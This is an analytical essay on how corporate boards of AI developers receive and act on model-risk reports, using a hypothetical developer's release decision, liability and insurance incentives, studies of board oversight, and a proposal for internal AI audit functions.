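After the second Boeing ruling, a board that intends to act on bad news has little to fear from a precise report, so vague reports mostly help a board that expects to go ahead anyway. A board might still feel safer hearing little, because a general quarterly report helps to show that a reporting system exists, while a precise one may contain a red flag.

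The reporting-system claim also does not remove one of the company's own reasons to stay ignorant of a model's dangers. If a model injures people, their lawyers will look for documents showing that the developer knew of the danger, and a jury may award higher damages if it did.

### A fully informed board that goes ahead

Suppose Tern, the imaginary developer worth $100 billion, is about to release a model when its researchers find a flaw. They estimate a 10 percent chance that the flaw will cause a serious accident. An accident would cost Tern $20 billion and outsiders $100 billion. Fixing the flaw first would delay the release and cost Tern $3 billion. The directors receive all of this in a clear report.

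If Tern's directors count only the company's money, they will release the model, because delaying it means a certain loss of $3 billion and releasing it means a 10 percent chance of losing $20 billion, or an expected loss of $2 billion. Being fully informed doesn't change their decision, even though the expected loss to everyone is 10 percent of $120 billion, or $12 billion, which is four times the cost of the delay.

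A clear report would have changed the decision if the flaw had been worse. Tern gains by delaying once the chance of an accident exceeds 15 percent, because 15 percent of the $20 billion it would lose in an accident equals the $3 billion cost of delay. For society as a whole, delay is worthwhile above 2.5 percent. Better reporting can therefore prevent the release of models with the most dangerous flaws, but when the chance of an accident is between 2.5 and 15 percent, the directors need a reason to wait other than the company's financial interest.

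| What the directors must take into account | Expected loss they count | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Only Tern's own losses | $2 billion | Release |
| Tern's losses, when it must also compensate outsiders | $10 billion, since Tern can lose no more than the $100 billion it is worth | Delay |
| The same, if Tern is worth only $25 billion | $2.5 billion | Release |
| Everyone's losses, weighed equally | $12 billion | Delay |
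| A law that forbids release until Tern fixes the flaw | Not relevant | Delay |

If releasing a model is unlawful, the Massey principle forbids directors who know this from weighing the costs and benefits of release at all. Telling directors about a flaw in the model then has a large effect, because they also learn that release would break the law. But this depends on a law against releasing a model with such a flaw, and SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

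The directors would also decide to wait if they gave outsiders' losses just over a tenth of the weight they give Tern's own, because the expected loss would then exceed $3 billion. A benefit corporation's directors must give outsiders' losses some weight, though not necessarily that much.

Executives who want to release the model can argue for a figure below 10 percent, and the board may have no independent way to judge who is right.

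The example can also show why Tern might avoid running the test. Suppose a jury would punish Tern for ignoring a written warning, raising the company's own cost of an accident from $20 billion to $35 billion. The expected loss from releasing a model with a known flaw would then be $3.5 billion, so an informed board would delay the release, which is the intended effect of putting a warning on record.

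But before the test, Tern thinks there is a one in four chance that the model has the flaw, and almost no danger if it doesn't. If Tern skips the test and releases the model, it expects to lose a quarter of $2 billion, or $500 million. If it runs the test, there is a one in four chance it will have to spend $3 billion on the delay, an expected cost of $750 million. Tern therefore does better by skipping the test, even though everyone together does much worse, with an expected loss of a quarter of $12 billion, or $3 billion.

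A penalty of a little more than $250 million for skipping the test would be enough to make Tern run it, if the authorities were sure to impose the penalty. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and it would apply only if Tern had promised the test in its framework. Making Tern compensate outsiders would also work, as long as it had the money, because it would then want to find the flaw.

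### Insurance, and companies that cannot pay

The directors would probably lose little of their own money in any of these cases. Nearly every large company buys directors' and officers' insurance, which usually covers the directors' legal costs and any settlement. Insurers paid the first Boeing settlement. Delaware lets companies buy this insurance even for damages that the company itself could not lawfully reimburse. Policies normally exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but often only after a court has established it in a final ruling, which gives both sides a good reason to settle earlier.

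Hamdani and Kastiel (2026) traced amendments to Delaware's corporate statute from 1967 to 2025 and found that legislators have repeatedly responded to court rulings. They describe a tension between setting standards for corporate insiders and protecting them from paying out of their own pockets. If a Delaware court made an AI developer's directors pay heavily for an accident, legislators might well soften the rule for future boards.

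Directors still risk losing their reputations and months of their time. An insurer could add to the pressure by charging more to a developer whose board hears nothing about its models. To set the extra charge accurately, the insurer would need to know how much board reporting affects the chance of an accident, and there have been too few serious AI accidents to tell.

Compensation also fails to deter a company that is too small relative to the harm it can cause. In the example, the threat of having to pay outsiders would make Tern delay the release only if Tern were worth at least $30 billion. For a start-up worth $25 billion, releasing the same model would still be the best choice for shareholders, even though an accident would bankrupt the company.

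Arlen and Kraakman address a similar problem. The law holds companies liable partly because employees can seldom pay for the harm they do, but company liability achieves less if the company cannot pay either. They note that when a company might go bankrupt, a duty to take particular precautions may work better than liability for the harm. The authorities can enforce such a duty before anyone is hurt, with a penalty the company can afford. A start-up worth $25 billion could pay a $250 million penalty for skipping a test, but it could not pay $100 billion to victims.

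Legislators could instead require developers to insure against harm to outsiders. That would help with moderate accidents but perhaps not with the worst ones, as Anthropic warns in its prospectus.

### What happened in other industries

No published study seems to have measured whether boards learned more, or products became safer, after the 2019 *Marchand* ruling. Researchers could compare companies incorporated in Delaware with those incorporated elsewhere, but fatal product failures are so rare that the comparison might show no effect even if the ruling had made products safer.

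Boeing is the best-known example of a company whose board greatly improved its reporting. In September 2019 the board set up a committee to oversee safety in the design, development, manufacture and delivery of the company's products, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Boeing Names New Safety Panel* (2019). A little over four years later, a door plug blew out of one of its planes. According to IndustryWeek's *Boeing presents safety roadmap in bid to reassure regulators*, a review prompted by the two earlier crashes found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees, and found that workers doubted they could complain about safety without retaliation. Directors can receive regular reports while the people who know most about safety problems keep quiet. But Boeing is one company, and nobody knows how many accidents its committee prevented.

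The most encouraging evidence concerns the legal duties of executives. In *Gantler v. Stephens* (January 2009), the Delaware Supreme Court held that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors. *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021) compared injuries at workplaces owned by companies incorporated in Delaware with injuries at similar workplaces owned by companies incorporated elsewhere. Over the two years after the ruling, injury rates at the Delaware companies fell by about 8 to 11 percent relative to the others. The two groups had followed similar trends before the ruling, and the study found no sign that the financial crisis had affected them differently.

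The improvement was greater at companies that already had a company-wide system for managing risk, and smaller at those short of money. Liability seems to have made executives use the systems they had. This is encouraging for the oversight duty that officers have clearly owed since the McDonald's ruling, but the study measured the effect of executives' duties, not of reports to boards.

Evidence on the threat of shareholder suits is weaker. Several studies assume that the risk of litigation fell suddenly when states passed laws that, like the Texas rule, make shareholders ask the board before they sue. *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks* (Donelson, Kettell and colleagues, 2022) found that these laws had no meaningful effect on derivative suits between 1996 and 2015. Those studies, including one on workplace safety, may therefore be measuring something other than the effect of litigation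 risk.

The make-up of the board may also matter. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began requiring listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), by Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang, compares companies that had to change their boards with companies that did not. Relative to the second group, the first group's injury and illness rates fell by 9 percent of the average rate, and its likelihood of a safety violation fell by 17 percent of the average. The first group also spent more on safety and more often tied the chief executive's pay to it.

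The gains were larger where the press paid more attention and where the risk of labour lawsuits was higher, which suggests that directors care about their reputations. They were smaller where companies faced more competition, which is discouraging because AI developers often give competition as a reason for moving quickly. Other researchers studying reforms of the same period found the opposite result, with injuries rising at companies whose boards became independent, so this evidence is unsettled.

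All of these studies count injuries to a company's own workers, which are frequent and costly to shareholders. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which a typical increase in injury rates (one standard deviation) reduced a company's value by 6.1 percent, so better oversight can reduce injuries and make shareholders richer. The same is true in the Tern example for flaws with more than a 15 percent chance of causing an accident. We can learn little from these studies about a danger that falls mostly on outsiders.

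Board committees have a mixed record. SafeWork NSW's *Strengthening the priority of WHS for business leaders phase 1 report* found that large Australian companies with a board committee for social responsibility tended to have better safety outcomes. But this may be because careful companies are more likely to set up such committees.

American banks can help separate the two explanations, because Congress required many of them to create a risk committee after the financial crisis. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) found that banks that acted only because of the law became no less risky afterwards, while banks that had set up a committee by choice had lower risk, especially if its members knew a lot about risk. The paper also reports interviews with 14 committee chairs, who described real scrutiny of managers but said that the tasks regulators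 required left less time for it.

A law that simply required every AI developer to have a safety committee might therefore achieve little at the developers that least wanted one. Committees lower in a company can also have little effect. Pennsylvania gives employers a 5 percent discount on workers' compensation insurance if they have a certified safety committee of staff and managers. Injuries at those employers did not fall more than at others, according to Safety+Health's *Safety committees see mixed success*.

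Directors also have limited time. *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026) reports that a typical board has ten members and meets about eight times a year, and that neither number has changed much even as regulators have added to the subjects boards must oversee. Directors of large companies may have to read hundreds of pages before a meeting. Overwhelmed directors fall back on mental shortcuts and put less effort into learning about unfamiliar subjects, which for most of them would include AI alignment.

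Shapira and colleagues want regulators to tell companies how to behave and to stop specifying who inside the company must do what. This is good advice in the Tern example, where a ban on releasing the flawed model works better than a rule about who reads the report. It is less convincing as a reason to keep model risk off the board's agenda. A company that sells little except AI models is unlikely to have many subjects more important than model risk, and its board could make time for it by hearing less about the others.

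The SEC's cyber rules are the closest precedent for mandatory disclosure, including the proposed item for AI incidents. The law firm Paul Hastings examined 75 disclosures that 48 companies made between December 2023 and October 2024. IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025) reports that the number of incidents disclosed rose by 60 percent after the rule took effect. But CyberScoop's *Study finds ‘significant uptick’ in cybersecurity disclosures to SEC* reports that fewer than a tenth of the disclosures described the incident's material impact.

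Boards seem to hear more about cyber risk than they used to. The consultancy EY found that 70 percent of Fortune 100 companies report that their head of information security briefs the board, up from 9 percent in 2018. The SEC's rules and a series of famous attacks may each have caused part of that rise, and some companies may only have started to report a practice they already had. These figures don't show that the rules made companies harder to hack.

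### An internal auditor for AI models

Many of the problems with board reports arise because managers write them. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes giving directors their own source of information. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's risk management works. They report directly to the board, usually to its audit committee, and are meant to be independent of senior managers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) also recommends internal audit for AI developers, and warns that checks on risk can become "purely performative" if nobody independent examines them.

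Schuett uses a common division of responsibility for risk. The teams that build and sell a product are the first to manage its risks, and risk specialists support and challenge them. Internal auditors are independent of both groups and tell the board how far it can trust those groups' reports. If a risk officer writes that a model is safe, for example, the auditor might add that the method behind that conclusion is flawed. An auditor at Anthropic could have told the board whether the evidence justified the words "very low risk" before METR said publicly that it did not.

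The auditors would look at how the developer chooses its tests, and might notice a dangerous capability that nobody had tested for. They could sit in when researchers discuss alarming results, since the people who build a model have reasons to play those results down. They could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its own safety framework. Employees could bring complaints to the auditors, who could take them to the board without asking the chief executive.

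Schuett acknowledges that auditors slow things down and that staff may resist people whose job is to find faults in their work. He thinks an audit might have delayed the release of GPT-4 by weeks or months, on top of the six months OpenAI had already spent testing and improving it. He regards such delays as good for society and possibly for the company, but the directors in the Tern example did not want to pay for a delay.

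Senior managers can also find informal ways to control auditors who are independent on paper. Schuett suggests using outside auditors and testers as well. A board could do more by appointing the head of audit itself, setting their pay and deciding whether to dismiss them. It would also have to consider any shares they held, because an auditor whose savings depend on the next launch is less independent of the people launching it.

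He is also concerned that the benefits depend on the people doing the audits. Few candidates understand both auditing and frontier AI, and there is no settled method for auditing a developer's safety work. He suggests that developers train auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. This may be harder than he makes it sound, because people who can find subtle faults in alignment tests could probably earn more by designing the tests.

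Auditors can also examine the wrong things, as Boeing's did before the 737 MAX crashes. An AI developer could likewise appoint excellent auditors who examine only its accounts. To prevent this, the board would need to include model risk in their instructions and ask to see the results.

Schuett wrote that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function covering these risks, and he doubted that all developers would adopt one voluntarily. The incentives that Arlen and Kraakman describe support his doubt, because a good auditor produces precise, credible warnings, which are the hardest for directors to explain away later. Schuett expects that regulation will eventually be necessary and may require internal audit.

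The proposal is still the most practical way to deal with reports that are late, vague or too optimistic, and it would cost a large developer very little. But it would not change what directors want. Tern's auditor could make sure the board knew about the flaw and its 10 percent chance of causing an accident, and the board could still release the model. If Tern had promised in its safety framework to fix such flaws before release, however, the auditor could also tell the directors that releasing the model would break the law.
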